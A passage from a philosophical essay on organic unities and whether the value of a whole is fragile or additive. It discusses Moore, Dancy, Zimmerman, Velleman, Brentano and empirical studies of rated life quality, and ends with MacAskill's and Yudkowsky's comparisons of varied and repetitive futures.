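Fletcher gives an example with invented numbers, in which person A takes pleasure in believing that person B admires him. The pleasure is worth 5 on its own. The table shows the value of each combination and what the pleasure must be worth on the conditional account to give the same total.

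| B's real attitude to A | Value of B's attitude | Moore: pleasure | Moore: value as a whole | Conditional account: pleasure | Total on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admiration | 5 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Indifference | 0 | 5 | −2 | 3 | 3 |
| Loathing | −5 | 5 | −10 | −5 | −10 |

If B's admiration gives way to indifference, the total falls from 20 to 3, a loss of 85 per cent. On both accounts, 5 of that loss is the value of the admiration itself. The other 12 comes from the value as a whole on Moore's account, and from the value of the pleasure on the conditional account. If B comes to loathe A instead, the total falls below zero. So how much value is lost with an ingredient can depend heavily on what replaces it.

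This comparison leaves out Dancy's claim, as Fletcher explains it, that a part can contribute less to a whole than the value it has there. The whole may then be worth less than the sum of its parts, even after the parts have changed in value. But the parts may also contribute all their value, so Dancy's account can still give wholes the same total value as Moore's does.

### Brown's case for Moore

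If the totals agree, we need some other reason to prefer one account. Brown (2007), in *Two Kinds of Holism about Values*, argued that the conditional account includes redundant values. It gives an object one value considered as a whole and others considered as a part of various larger things, but Brown thought we needed only the first.

Fletcher replied that Moore can give each object a single value only by assigning values to more objects. Dancy can assign three values to A's pleasure, one for each of B's possible attitudes, while Moore has to assign values to three different combinations of pleasure and attitude. The two accounts therefore seem equally complicated, so simplicity doesn't settle the matter in Moore's favour. Fletcher added that Dancy's account may fit our judgments better, because we seem to judge the pleasure itself differently in the three cases.

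Both sides have also appealed to a link between values and reasons. Dancy (2003), in *Are there organic unities?*, used this link to support his own account. Roughly, he worried that on Moore's view we could have a reason to protect a part with no value, merely because a valuable whole depends on it. Brown argued that the same link favours Moore. Dancy's worry doesn't seem decisive, because Moore could say that our reason to protect the part comes from the value of the whole.

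Even if Brown's point about redundancy doesn't refute Dancy, it explains why the dispute makes no difference to fragility. The test for collapse compares only the value of the original whole with the value of what remains. Both are values as a whole in Brown's sense, so the test doesn't use the value that the conversation has as a part of the evening.

The conditional account does require more care in judging what remains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if things change in value with their surroundings, Moore's method of imagining them in isolation won't reliably show what they are worth elsewhere. When a happy man loses his good will, what remains is a happy man without a good will, not happiness existing alone. Moore would also have to judge this combination, which may be much worse than happiness by itself.

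### Could every good depend on one condition?

The mere fact that parts change in value therefore does not make wholes more fragile than Moore's principle does, but a condition shared by every good would. Suppose a good will is worth 60, and happiness is worth 40 in someone who has a good will and nothing in anyone else. Losing happiness leaves 60 of the original 100, while losing the good will leaves nothing. Adding friendship, health and knowledge would not prevent this total loss if they too are good only in someone with a good will. Kant thought the good will was worth far more than everything it could do to satisfy our inclinations. If we can put that comparison into numbers, losing happiness always removes less than half of the total value.

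Kant's spectator provides some support for this condition, but the case is extreme, since the being he observes has no trace of a good will and enjoys unbroken prosperity. We could share the spectator's reaction and still think that an ordinary, rather selfish person's happiness is worth a great deal. The spectator may also be reacting partly to the being's wickedness, which would be there even if it were miserable. In *The Good Will*, Allen Wood reads Kant as saying that a will that is not good greatly diminishes the value of other goods or even turns them from good to bad. If it only diminishes their value, whether the whole collapses depends on how much value remains.

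Korsgaard (1986), in *Aristotle and Kant on the Source of Value*, gives a more general argument. We justify means by their ends, but most of our ends are good only because of human needs and the conditions of human life. We can therefore ask what justifies those ends, and keep asking this of each answer. If a complete justification is possible, we must eventually reach something unconditionally good, which will be the source of the value of everything else.

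Even if all such series of questions have to end, they need not all end in the same place. Friendship and beauty might each have a value that needs no further justification. They would then be two unconditional goods, and losing one could leave the other untouched. Korsgaard also finds an argument of this kind in Aristotle, for whom the source of value is contemplation, the activity that makes it worth being human at all. She observes that Aristotle and Kant each come close to denying that the other's candidate could be the source of value. So even someone persuaded that value has a single source has no easy way to tell what it is.

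Animals and babies are a problem for Kant's candidate. Neither a dog enjoying a walk nor a laughing baby has a good will in Kant's sense, yet their happiness seems good. Crisp (2007), in *Ethics without reasons?*, argues against Dancy that some reasons seem never to vary, such as the reason not to make a non-rational being suffer. If a dog's pain is bad whatever the dog's character, it is hard to see why its pleasure should be worthless because the dog lacks a good will. A Kantian could apply the condition only to beings capable of a good will, but then the happiness of dogs and babies would keep its value even if every good will disappeared.

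Consciousness is a more plausible candidate for a universal condition of value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in *Ethics* (1912) Moore came to hold that every intrinsic good involves some state of consciousness, and perhaps some pleasure. This is compatible with his view that parts keep their value, since a necessary ingredient need not be valuable itself. Earlier, in *Principia Ethica*, he had asked readers to compare a beautiful world of mountains, rivers and sunsets with an ugly one, both without minds. He thought the beautiful world better. Anyone who agrees must deny that all value depends on consciousness. Korsgaard defends a different universal condition in *Natural History of the Good Selections* (2025). She argues that nothing is good unless it is good for someone, which would also make the unseen mountains worthless.

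Dancy's version of the conditional account gives the least support to any condition of this kind. If a feature can matter in one setting and not in another, there is no particular reason to expect any one feature to be necessary in all of them. "Nothing is good without a good will" is also the sort of universal principle that a particularist hopes to do without.

For a realist, a universal condition must also be independent of anyone's attitudes. Langton describes several ways the value of happiness might depend on a good will. On Korsgaard's interpretation of Kant, happiness is good because a person with a good will chooses it, so its value does depend on someone's attitude. Langton thinks Kant's main reason for the condition was instead that only people with a good will deserve to be happy. Whether a person deserves happiness doesn't depend on anyone's approval, so a realist can accept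 this version.

Even then, the condition applies to one person at a time. If one of the friends at dinner turns out to be a thorough villain, his enjoyment may be worth nothing, but the other's may be worth as much as before. All value would be lost only if nobody had a good will. A single condition also makes only one ingredient essential, whereas Yudkowsky claimed that losing either novelty or consciousness would be disastrous. Both could be universal conditions, but novelty is a much weaker candidate than consciousness. If nothing were good without novelty, the second of two exactly similar happy dinners would be worth nothing.

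## The view that value always adds up

Moore and Dancy both deny that we can find a whole's value by adding up the values its parts have independently. Defenders of the additive view think such sums go wrong because people add up the wrong things, and that total value is always the sum of the values of its basic bearers. A basic bearer is a state whose intrinsic value does not derive from the value of any of its parts. If this view is correct, there are no organic unities, and we might expect fragility to disappear too.

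### Counting each good once

Anyone who adds up value needs a rule about which parts to count. In the dinner example, the food, music and conversation were worth 2, 1 and 7. But each pair of these is also a part of the evening, and the three pairs are worth 3, 9 and 8. If we add the values of all six parts, we get 30 instead of 10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* gives a similar example, in which the total for a whole made up of three independent goods rises from 60 to 180. Even people who think value is additive must therefore admit that Moore's principle is true in one sense. But the discrepancy comes only from double counting, so it doesn't support his claim that combinations have value of their own.

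We can also count a single good more than once by describing it in more or less detail. Perrine (2023), in *Towards an Account of Basic Final Value*, imagines George enjoying his favourite beer after a hard day at work. George has some pleasure, he has some pleasure in his beer, and he has a great deal of pleasure in his beer. These facts are different because the first could be true without the second, and the second without the third. But George enjoyed himself only once, so adding up the value of all three would overcount his pleasure. The same mistake would exaggerate how useful drinking the beer was, because drinking it brought about all three facts.

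In 1967 Gilbert Harman was one of the first to argue that we need a notion of basic value to avoid such distortions. On his view, we add up only the basic values, and everything else gets its value from them. Harman gave no precise account of which states are basic. In 1974 Warren Quinn proposed that they are states in which a particular conscious individual stands at a definite point on some scale that matters to value, such as happiness, virtue or wisdom. Fred Feldman, in *Basic Intrinsic Value* (2000), thought that a basic bearer of value must attribute a core valuable property to something and contain all the essential information and nothing extraneous. Perrine objects that neither proposal implies the one thing that seems obvious about George, which is that if his great pleasure in the beer is a basic bearer, then his merely having some pleasure is not another one.

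Adding also seems unsuited to some states. If John's being pleased is worth 10, it is hard to say which values we should add to find the value of his *not* being pleased, or of the fact that either he is pleased or Jane is displeased. Quinn, and later Erik Carlson, worked out other ways to calculate such values from the basic ones. Feldman claimed only that the value of an entire world is a sum.

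Feldman also required that no organic unity could defeat (cancel or reverse) the value of a basic bearer. This comes close to assuming the additive view, because basic values will add up if a state counts as basic only when its surroundings can't alter what it contributes. That leaves the questions of whether any states meet the requirement and how large they have to be.

### States too thin to have value

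In *The Nature of Intrinsic Value* (2001), Michael Zimmerman offered a way to find basic bearers in cases that seem to need organic unities, and he defended it again in *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities* (2015). Suppose a man enjoys seeing his rival break a leg, and his enjoyment is worth −10, while the mere fact that he is pleased is worth 5. The rival's pain can't supply the missing −15, because the man's enjoyment would be just as malicious if the rival were only pretending to be hurt. The enjoyment therefore looks like an organic unity.

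Zimmerman denies that the mere fact that the man is pleased is worth 5. He holds that it has no value at all, not even neutral value, because it leaves open what the man is pleased about. On this account, a state has basic value if it has value and none of its proper parts does. The man's pleasure at his rival's pain would then have a basic value of −10, with no part whose value conflicts with that total.

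The main argument for this relies on a link between values and attitudes that many philosophers accept, including some who believe in organic unities. If something is good, it is fitting for anyone who contemplates it to favour it for its own sake. But when a man gloats over an injury, there seems to be nothing to celebrate, not even the fact that he is pleased. It would be equally odd to deplore that fact by itself, since it would also be true if his pleasure were innocent. Zimmerman concludes that we should withhold any such attitude until we know more.

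He adds that even a very simple form of hedonism needs states without value. Suppose the value of a pleasure is its duration multiplied by its intensity. Ten minutes of pleasure at intensity 5 are then worth 50, but "John is pleased" specifies neither duration nor intensity, so we can't calculate a value for it. An earlier paper, *Two kinds of holism about values*, dismissed as absurd the view that values always add up and never change with their surroundings. Zimmerman accepts both claims, but his version is harder to dismiss because he doesn't assign a value to every part.

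### Parts of states

This argument depends on what counts as part of a state. On Judith Thomson's account, if someone runs from A to B and back, the outward run is part of the whole run, much as half a ball is part of the ball. Zimmerman finds this attractive but can't see how it would make the man's being pleased a part of his being pleased at someone's pain. He prefers an account based on Jaegwon Kim's, on which a state consists of an individual having a property at a time. The man is pleased *in virtue of* being pleased at his rival's pain, so Zimmerman counts the less specific state as part of the more specific one. (If Dave's drinking water and Fiona's eating fish form a combined state, each of those is also a part of it.)

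A part in this sense may be unable to exist alone, which is a problem for Moore's method of isolation. Noah Lemos, who defends organic unities, agrees with Zimmerman that we shouldn't take the method literally. The man's pleasure can't be all that exists, because it requires at least the man and a time. But we can concentrate on the state itself and ignore whatever surrounds it.

Even then, it is easy to confuse *being pleased* with *being just pleased*. A person is just pleased when nothing else of moral importance is true of the pleasure, so that it is neither fitting nor unfitting and neither deserved nor undeserved. Zimmerman is willing to suppose that such a pleasure is good. But the gloating man's pleasure is unfitting, so he isn't just pleased, and we can learn nothing about any part of his state from the value of such a pleasure.

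This is a serious objection to some of Moore's arguments. His imagined universe containing only consciousness of pleasure may show what pleasure is worth when it has no object. But a woman's pleasure in a landscape has an object, so her experience doesn't contain objectless pleasure. Moore's judgment about that universe may therefore be correct and still not give the value of any part of her experience.

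### What defenders of organic unities can say

Lemos replies that we should prefer John's being pleased to Jane's being in pain, even if we know nothing more about either. If that preference is fitting, both states seem to have value after all. Zimmerman answers that we prefer the first for the sake of some more specific state that underlies it. This answer works well for a simple hedonist, who thinks every specific pleasure is good and every specific pain is bad. It works less well if some pleasures are evil and some pains are good, because then the preference rests on a guess about which kind each one is.

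Lemos also objects that some states may have no exact value. The badness of gloating may depend on how much pain the man thinks his rival is in, and an imagined pain need not have any precise intensity. Zimmerman suggests adding ranges instead of numbers. A state worth between −12 and −8 and another worth between 3 and 5 would together be worth between −9 and −3. Lemos doubts that we can assign the ranges accurately. Zimmerman grants that if we could not do this even in principle, he would have to settle for the vaguer claim that a whole's value is always proportionate to its basic values.

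Perrine argues against the idea that a basic bearer has no valuable parts. Suppose one basic bearer is the fact that Tully acted kindly from a stable character trait, with benevolence proportionate to the act. It seems just as appropriate to value the less specific fact that he acted kindly from such a trait with *some* benevolence. On Zimmerman's account, that fact is part of the more specific one, which therefore has a valuable part and isn't basic. Perrine would instead define a basic bearer by how much information it contains. It should include whatever affects which favourable attitudes are appropriate, such as how much George enjoyed his beer, and leave out whatever doesn't, such as the fact that it was a Tuesday. This keeps the idea of basic value but gives up the claim that everything less specific is worthless.

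Zimmerman's strategy also works badly for compassion. Suppose Jane is pained by Mary's pain, and that her compassion is good. Unlike the gloating, this seems to call for mixed feelings, because we can admire Jane's response and still be sorry that she is suffering. In his book Zimmerman treated the two cases alike, but he now thinks that was a mistake. He grants, for the sake of argument, that Jane's suffering is bad, and suggests that another part of her state, her experiencing an appropriate emotion, makes up for it. He admits he has no argument for this, but he knows of no good reason to reject it.

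There is some reason to be suspicious of counting the appropriateness of Jane's compassion as a further part. Her compassion is appropriate because of how it relates to Mary's pain, and the value of two things standing in a certain relation is what Moore meant by value as a whole. W. D. Ross, who also believed in organic unities, had already objected that we can't fairly count the fact that elements occur together in certain relations as a further element. If additive theorists are allowed to count such relations as parts, they can match any total Moore proposes. Suppose the suffering is worth −5 and the compassion 3. If Moore says that the combination contributes 8, Zimmerman could say that the appropriateness contributes 8.

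Defenders of organic unities have one more reply, an analogy with reasons for belief. If a ball looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe that it is red, but not if you learn that you have an eye disorder that makes green things look red. Perhaps malice cancels the goodness of pleasure in the same way. Zimmerman answers that the analogy supports only the claim that the man's pleasure *would* have been good elsewhere, which he accepts. He objects to the claim that it *is* good while the man gloats. But Hurka defines an organic unity by the values its parts would have outside it, so by his definition the gloating might still be an organic unity even if Zimmerman is right about the pleasure.

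### Kagan's additive fallacy

Philosophers often rely on addition when they compare two cases that differ in only one respect. James Rachels compared a man who drowns his young cousin for an inheritance with another who has the same motive but only watches as his cousin accidentally drowns. The two men seem to behave equally badly, so Rachels concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. Kagan (1988) rejected this kind of inference in *The additive fallacy*. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains, he thought it assumed that an act's moral status is the sum of each factor's separate effect.

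Kagan objects that another pair of cases may give the opposite result. A surgeon who kills one patient to save five others seems to do something terrible, whereas a surgeon who lets one patient die because she is busy saving five does not. If Rachels's pair proves that killing is no worse than letting die, this pair proves that it is worse. These conclusions can't both be true, so a factor that makes no difference in one comparison may still make a large difference in another. Kagan also asks why the factors should combine by addition, when they might just as well combine by multiplication.

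Kagan was arguing about the moral status of acts, not the value of states. In both operating theatres, one patient dies and five live. Someone might therefore hold that the two outcomes are equally good, that their value is a simple sum, and that only one of the surgeons acts wrongly. So Kagan's argument does not refute an additive theory of value, but it does give us a reason for caution when we test for essential ingredients. If removing the music from a dinner lowers the evening's value by a tenth, we can't infer that music matters equally little at a concert. An additive theorist can agree, because only the values of whole basic bearers have to add up, and the factors inside a bearer may combine in any way.

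We can't turn multiplication back into addition by changing the scale, because we have defined amounts of value by gambles, as Moorhouse and MacAskill do. If a state's value is the product of its beauty and its truth, then the logarithm of its value is the sum of their logarithms. But on our definition, a state worth 100 is exactly as good as an even chance of a state worth 200 or extinction. The logarithms of 100 and 200 are 2 and about 2.3, which would give a different answer about the gamble. Carlson also takes such problems of scale seriously, and has criticised Moore's definitions of an organic unity partly on grounds of measurement.

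### Which division is the right one?

Graham Oddie has argued that additivity appears to lead to the absurd conclusion that nothing is more valuable than anything else. To see how the problem can arise, suppose a woman believes either that her friend is in the next room or that he isn't. His being there adds 6 to the value of the situation, and her believing he is there adds 2.

| | She believes he is there | She believes he is not |
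|---|---|---|
| He is there | 8 | 6 |
| He is not there | 2 | 0 |

These values add up if the two factors are his presence and her belief. But we could also describe the same four situations by what she believes and whether she is correct. Being correct raises the value from 2 to 8 if she believes he is there, but lowers it from 6 to 0 if she believes he isn't. The values no longer add up under this description, because the effect of being correct depends on what she believes.

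For the values to add up on both descriptions, his presence would have to add as much as it subtracts, so it would have to be worth nothing. If we use his presence and the correctness of her belief as the factors, the same reasoning shows that her belief would have to be worth nothing too. So value can add up on every description only if all four situations are equally good.

An additive theorist needs some reason to prefer one way of dividing the world into factors. Oddie observed that the factors would seem to need a metaphysically privileged status, like the elementary facts of logical atomism, a doctrine that few philosophers now accept. To save additivity without going that far, he suggested that we treat it as an ideal that guides our search for intrinsic values. This seems reasonable, but we can't use such an ideal to rule out fragile wholes in advance. If truth matters a great deal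 to value, correctness may be a better factor than the presence of the friend, and we have to settle that by thinking about cases.

### Fragility without organic unities

Suppose the additive view is right, and the enjoyment of a real and beautiful landscape is a single basic bearer of value worth 100. If we remove the enjoyment, the beauty or the reality, that state no longer exists and all 100 units are lost. This loss doesn't involve an organic unity, because the total was a sum with only one term.

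What remains may still have value, however. A woman who loses the real landscape may enjoy an imaginary one instead. Her enjoyment of it is another specific state, and may also be a basic bearer of value. If enjoying the real landscape is worth 100 and enjoying the imaginary one is worth 60, she loses 40 per cent. If she sees the real landscape but feels nothing, that may be worth 2, so she loses 98 per cent. These numbers fit Moore's judgments that feeling is essential and that truth enhances value. Zimmerman claims that bare states, such as being pleased, have no value, but this doesn't imply that such losses are total, because nobody is ever left in a bare state.

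The additive view can also accommodate Yudkowsky's pair of examples about discovery and feeling, which are hard to explain on the plain additive picture. Suppose conscious discovery is a basic bearer of value worth 100, while unconscious discovery and the mere feeling of discovery are each worth 1. Then discovery and consciousness are both essential. Someone who rejects Moore's principle to avoid fragility would still need a separate argument against these numbers.

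The two sides may seem to differ only in how they count the same value. Moore would explain the 100 by saying that discovery and consciousness are each worth 1 and that their combination adds 98. The additive theorist counts the same 100 as the value of a single item. Zimmerman is not sure that the dispute has any real significance, because both sides typically agree about how good the wholes are. At one extreme, he notes, a theorist might say that only the entire world has basic value. Value would then be additive by definition, yet a world could still lose all its value because it lacked a single ingredient, whichever ingredient that was.

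In *The Significance of Value Additivity*, Brown (2020) argues that additivity matters only for roughly the kinds of wholes and parts that can exist independently of each other. This explains why it makes so little difference whether the gloating man's bare pleasure is worth 5 or has no value, because no situation could contain that bare pleasure without some more specific one. Two people's pleasures can exist apart, so it matters whether their values add up.

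The additive view therefore has substantial implications once it limits how large basic bearers of value can be. Suppose that none is larger than one person's experience at one time, and that a future contains a million equally good conscious discoveries. Spoiling one discovery would destroy a millionth of the total value, even though consciousness is essential to each, while removing consciousness from all of them would destroy almost all of it.

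However, if the basic bearers of value are single experiences, earlier events can't affect the value of a later experience. So if one superb experience is worth 100, a million identical ones are worth 100 million, and the mind that replays its best moment forever creates a magnificent future. Anyone who agrees with Yudkowsky that such a future is nearly worthless must reject additivity or accept basic bearers that extend over many experiences, perhaps over a whole life.

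## Wholes as large as a life or a world

Moore's main examples of organic unities are single states of mind, such as a woman's enjoyment of a landscape. A future that repeats one excellent experience forever can include all the ingredients he listed (the perception, the feeling and the true belief) in every repetition. If anything is missing, it is missing from the series as a whole. Several philosophers have applied the idea of an organic unity to wholes as large as a life or a world.

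### Variety and progress

Franz Brentano, who wrote about such wholes before Moore did, thought that the arrangement of good things matters as well as their amount. Roderick Chisholm set out Brentano's views in *Brentano and Intrinsic Value* (1986), and Floyd (2019) explains them in *Organic Unities: A Response to the Problem of Evil*. One of Brentano's principles, the good of variety (*bonum variationis*), is that two different kinds of good thing make a better combination than two of the same kind, other things being equal. If you have a beautiful painting worth 10, you do better to add a piece of music worth 10 than a second painting worth 10. Another principle, the good of progress (*bonum progressionis*), is that a situation that gets better is preferable to one that gets worse, even if both contain the same total amount of good.

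Simple addition can't capture either principle. The two paintings add up to 20, just as the painting and the music do, and days worth 1, 2 and 3 add up to 6 in any order. Zimmerman suspects additive theorists can explain both goods without organic unities, though he leaves the question open. But he could hardly treat a happy day the way he treats the bare fact that someone is pleased, because it would be strange to say the day has no value until we know what the other days were like.

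We can use Brentano's principles to tell which of two wholes is better, but not by how much. Someone who accepts the good of variety could value the painting and the music together at 21 or at 40. The two paintings in his example presumably differ from each other, so the example is less uniform than exact repetition. The good of progress gives no special reason to condemn a future that repeats one experience, since such a future never gets worse.

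### Outweighed goods and defeated goods

Chisholm contrasted organic unities with what he called mere sums, in which good and bad parts outweigh or balance each other. Suppose the conversation at a dinner with friends is worth 7, and one of the friends has a toothache worth −9. The toothache outweighs the conversation, so the evening is worth −2, but the conversation is still worth 7, and a painkiller would bring the total back to 7.

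In an organic unity, the whole can *defeat* the goodness of a part even when no bad part outweighs it. Chisholm's example is malicious pleasure, as when a man gloats over his rival's injury. He thought the man's being pleased is good, taken by itself. Yet the gloating is bad even if the injury is faked and there is no actual pain to outweigh the pleasure.

In *Chisholm's definition of organic unity*, Lemos quotes a definition that draws this distinction without adding up values. A whole defeats some of a part's goodness if the part is good and better than the whole, and any bad part that is worse than the whole lies inside that good part. The toothache is worse than the evening and lies outside the conversation, so the evening does not defeat any of the conversation's goodness. The gloating has no bad part that is both worse than the whole and outside the good part.

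Zimmerman distinguishes three degrees of defeat. A whole mitigates a part's goodness if the whole is still good but less so than the part, nullifies it if the whole is not good at all, and inverts it if the whole is bad. Nullification is the closest notion in this literature to collapse, because the good part remains and nothing bad offsets it, yet the whole has no positive value. Yudkowsky's future without boredom has the same structure. Each moment is superb and nothing hurts, so there is no evil to outweigh the good. If each moment is good by itself but the whole future is worth nothing, the repetition must defeat the moments' goodness.

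But collapse does not always involve defeat. Chisholm compares a whole with one of its parts, whereas the test for collapse compares it with the same whole before it lost an ingredient. Suppose a million different experiences are worth 1 each and a million altogether, while a million identical ones are worth only 1,000 altogether. Removing the variety destroys 99.9 per cent of the value. The repetitive series may still be better than any shorter part of it, in which case there is no defeat by Chisholm's definition.

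### The shape of a life

In *Well-Being and Time*, David Velleman (1991) argues that the order of events matters to how well a life goes. One life begins with a deprived childhood and a troubled youth, and after many struggles ends in success and a peaceful retirement. Another begins with a blissful childhood and early triumphs, and ends in misery. We can suppose that every moment in one life matches an equally good moment in the other, so the totals are the same. Velleman thinks most people would still consider the improving life better. His argument requires only that their judgment be reasonable, not that it be right, because if well-being simply added up, we could dismiss their judgment without thinking about the two lives at all.

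Someone who thinks the value of a life is the sum of the value of its parts may suspect that we tacitly treat the joys and miseries of adulthood as more intense than those of childhood. Velleman doubts this, because people who prefer the improving life don't usually think that the best retirement is better than the best childhood. He also argues that if value added up in this way, each happy year would permanently raise the lowest value a life could fall to, but readers of a biography don't think after a few chapters that its subject has already secured fifteen years' worth of value. This argument seems weaker than his comparison of the two lives, because fifteen happy years are worth something whatever happens next, and it isn't absurd to count them.

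The philosopher Michael Slote suggested that goods simply matter more when they come late. He compared a politician who achieves power after years without it with one who wins the same office young and then loses it forever. Velleman replies that if we offered a politician ten years of success and told him nothing else about his life, he probably wouldn't care much whether they came in his thirties or his fifties. He would care whether they came after a rise or before a fall. Events get their meaning from their place in a story, and this affects what they contribute to the life. An election victory can make years of struggle worthwhile, whereas a lottery win that made the politician equally happy would make the struggle pointless.

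In another of Velleman's examples, you spend ten unhappy years in a marriage. In one version you then divorce and immediately marry someone else happily, and in the other the first marriage becomes happy. You are equally well off at every moment in both versions, but he thinks the second version may be better because the bad years led to something good. He doesn't think this is only because you got what you wanted. Even if you had always wished just as strongly to start again with someone new, but never acted on that wish, he would still prefer the version in which your efforts to save the first marriage succeed.

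He makes a similar point about learning from misfortune. A person who suffers a tragedy could gain just as much knowledge by reading an encyclopedia, but this would only offset the loss, whereas learning from the tragedy redeems it. This resembles Chisholm's distinction between outweighing and defeating, which applies to evils as well as goods. The knowledge from the encyclopedia outweighs the misfortune, while the lesson defeats some of its badness.

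Even if Velleman is right that the politician who rose early and fell has a worse life than the one who rose late, he gives no reason to think that the first politician's years of success were worth almost nothing. Velleman is also concerned with what is good for a person. Zimmerman points out that this can differ from what makes the world better, since a malicious pleasure might improve a man's own life and still make the world worse. So even if a rising life is better for the person who lives it, we need a further argument to show that the world is better for containing it.

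In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), Robert Nozick suggested that a thing's intrinsic value is its degree of organic unity, meaning the extent to which it unifies diverse material. A good painting, for example, brings many different colours and shapes into a single design. The proposal applies to worlds as easily as to lives. Organic unities in Moore's sense, by contrast, need not be diverse and may be bad.

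Nozick's proposal seems to count heavily against a world of repetition, because a million copies of one experience contain hardly more diversity than a single copy, though how heavily depends on whether a great deal of unity can make up for a lack of diversity. The proposal also doesn't fit every judgment about value. A highly organised campaign of persecution may unify very diverse material, but that doesn't seem to make it good.

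### Effects, and what ratings of lives can show

Variety keeps people interested and progress gives them hope, so perhaps we value both only for their effects. Heathwood, citing Fred Feldman's *Pleasure and the Good Life* (2004), suggests this may be enough to explain away our intuitions about these cases. We are so used to repetition causing boredom that we may not really imagine a life in which it doesn't.

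Noah Lemos maintains in *Summation, Variety, and Indeterminate Value* (2010) that variety remains a serious problem for theories that add up value. Defenders of this view compare a life of suitably different days with a life that repeats the same day, where both have the same number of equally good days. Boredom would already have lowered the value of the later days, so if they are as good as the first, boredom can't explain why the repetitive life seems worse. This answers the claim that variety matters only through its effects within the case. But our intuitions may still be misleading here because they were formed by ordinary cases.

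Lemos adds that if variety matters, we should reject some kinds of argument about which states have intrinsic value. For example, if the thousandth copy of an experience adds nothing to a world, it doesn't follow that the experience has no value, because the first copy might have added a great deal.

Others defend the additive approach to lives. Richard Kraut, in a chapter also called *Well-Being and Time*, holds that we assess a life by adding the good and subtracting the bad, and that its story matters only when it affects the person's experience. In *A new well-being atomism*, Hersch and Weltman also argue that a life's value depends solely on the value of its moments, but they want their account of moments to capture what critics say such views leave out. One way to do this would be to let a moment's value depend on what comes before or after it, so that the happy ending of a marriage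 could make the troubled years worth more. That would reach Velleman's verdict while still adding up the value of moments, much as Dancy's account can match Moore's totals.

Psychologists have studied whether people judge a life by adding up its good and bad years. In *End Effects of Rated Life Quality*, Diener, Wirtz and Oishi (2001) report three studies in which participants largely ignored how long a life lasted and gave great weight to how it ended. Participants rated a wonderful life that ended abruptly above the same life with some mildly pleasant years added. The researchers named this the James Dean effect, after the film star who died at 24. They also found an Alexander Solzhenitsyn effect, in which participants rated a terrible life as more desirable if it continued for some moderately bad years.

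In one of the stories, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), a woman called Jen is extremely happy until she dies instantly in a car accident, at either 30 or 60. In another version she lives five years longer, and those years are pleasant but less happy than the rest. Doubling the length of Jen's life made no difference to how desirable people thought it was, but adding the five years made it seem less desirable.

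A believer in the good of progress could defend part of this pattern, because Jen's longer life declines at the end and the terrible life improves. But the extra years also lowered participants' estimates of Jen's *total* happiness, even though adding pleasant years can't reduce a total. The same mistake may have influenced their judgments of how desirable her life was. The good of progress also gives no reason to think that 60 extremely happy years are no better than 30.

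Later research suggests a similar confusion. In two studies whose participants included undergraduates, Rozin and Stellar (2009), in *Posthumous events affect rated quality and happiness of lives*, found that events after someone's death changed ratings of the quality and happiness of that person's life. It is reasonable to think that the failure of someone's work after her death makes her life less successful, but much harder to believe that it changes how happy she was.

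Trout's *Happy Endings and Illusions of Narrative Coherence* discusses such findings alongside Velleman's work and notes that our memories of an experience are less accurate than a diary kept at the time. You may remember a holiday as much better than it was and go back because of it. Daily Philosophy's *Happy Endings* describes another possible bias. When we compare a rising life with a falling one, we may look mainly at the years ahead of someone our own age, and the rising life has more happiness in its second half.

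These results show that people do not judge lives by adding up the value of their years, but they can't settle whether value itself adds up, because if realism is true everyone could be wrong about it. They do give us reason to put less trust in quick judgments about the shape of a life, especially when the judge sees only one version. Velleman's comparison is less vulnerable, since he puts the two lives side by side and says their totals are equal. Still, a reader who gives too much weight to endings may find his conclusion more obvious than it is.

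### A world that repeats one excellent experience

Yudkowsky thought that losing variety would be far worse than a disappointing ending. *In Praise of Boredom* puts boredom beside sympathy and consciousness at the top of a short list of human qualities. He called making such a list a fool's errand, but said that losing any one of these qualities would lose "most of the expected value of the Future". "Most" could mean 60 per cent, so this is weaker than his later claim that a future without boredom would be worth almost nothing. He thought we seek novelty for its own sake, not merely to find better things to do.

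Whether an activity is novel depends on how we describe it. Yudkowsky imagines a conscious chess computer that enjoys every game because the positions and opponents are always new. Then it gains access to its own program and sees that it has been running the same code over and over. He concludes that novelty matters mainly at a middle level, between things as basic as breathing and things as general as thinking. Roughly, he thinks something is novel if we can still learn from it.

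Some of his readers objected that many people happily succeed in the same way year after year, and that others still enjoy Mario Kart after thousands of games. This isn't decisive, since a realist can reply that these people are missing something, and even Mario Kart has different races. But the examples suggest that enjoying the same thing repeatedly can be a good part of a life. Another reader thought we might need to value whole sequences, such as strawberries on Tuesday and blueberries on Wednesday, instead of valuing "eating strawberries" at all. That is a holist's answer, but it doesn't settle how much worse a week of strawberries would be.

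It also matters whether the repetition occurs within one life or across many. A single mind might relive one moment forever, or a vast number of people might each live the same excellent life once, in which case no individual's life need be repetitive. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by William MacAskill based on joint work with Christian Tarsney, compares two worlds with equally many people. In Variety, people live very good but very different lives. In Homogeneity, everyone is a copy of the best-off person in Variety. MacAskill thinks Variety is better, but most theories that compare populations imply the opposite.

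Suppose the lives in Variety are worth between 90 and 100 each. If we raise them all to 100 without making them more alike, the result is better, because some people gain and nobody loses. This improved world has the same number of lives worth 100 as Homogeneity. If only the number of lives at each level matters, the two are equally good, so Homogeneity is better than the original Variety. Anyone who prefers Variety must deny that the value of a world depends only on how well off its people are.

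If the lives in Variety are worth 95 on average, preferring them to identical lives worth 100 shows only that uniformity removes more than 5 per cent of a world's value, not that it removes nearly all of it. Suppose uniformity removed 99 per cent, and that a varied world's value is proportional to how good its lives are. We would then have to prefer varied lives worth slightly more than 1 each to the same number of identical lives worth 100. We would be choosing lives barely worth living over wonderful ones, merely because the wonderful ones are alike. Few people who prefer Variety to Homogeneity have thereby agreed to this.

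The judgment is easier to share within a single life. MacAskill asks whether you would rather have an extremely long life of many wonderful experiences or one that repeats your single best moment. He thinks many people would refuse the repetition even if it never bored them. He then argues that the boundaries between people may not matter much morally, so if we want variety within a life, we should also want it across lives. But a woman who has lived one rich and happy life misses nothing if she has a distant duplicate, whereas a mind that only repeats one moment never does anything else. That seems a good reason to treat the cases differently, even for someone who accepts the value of variety in both.

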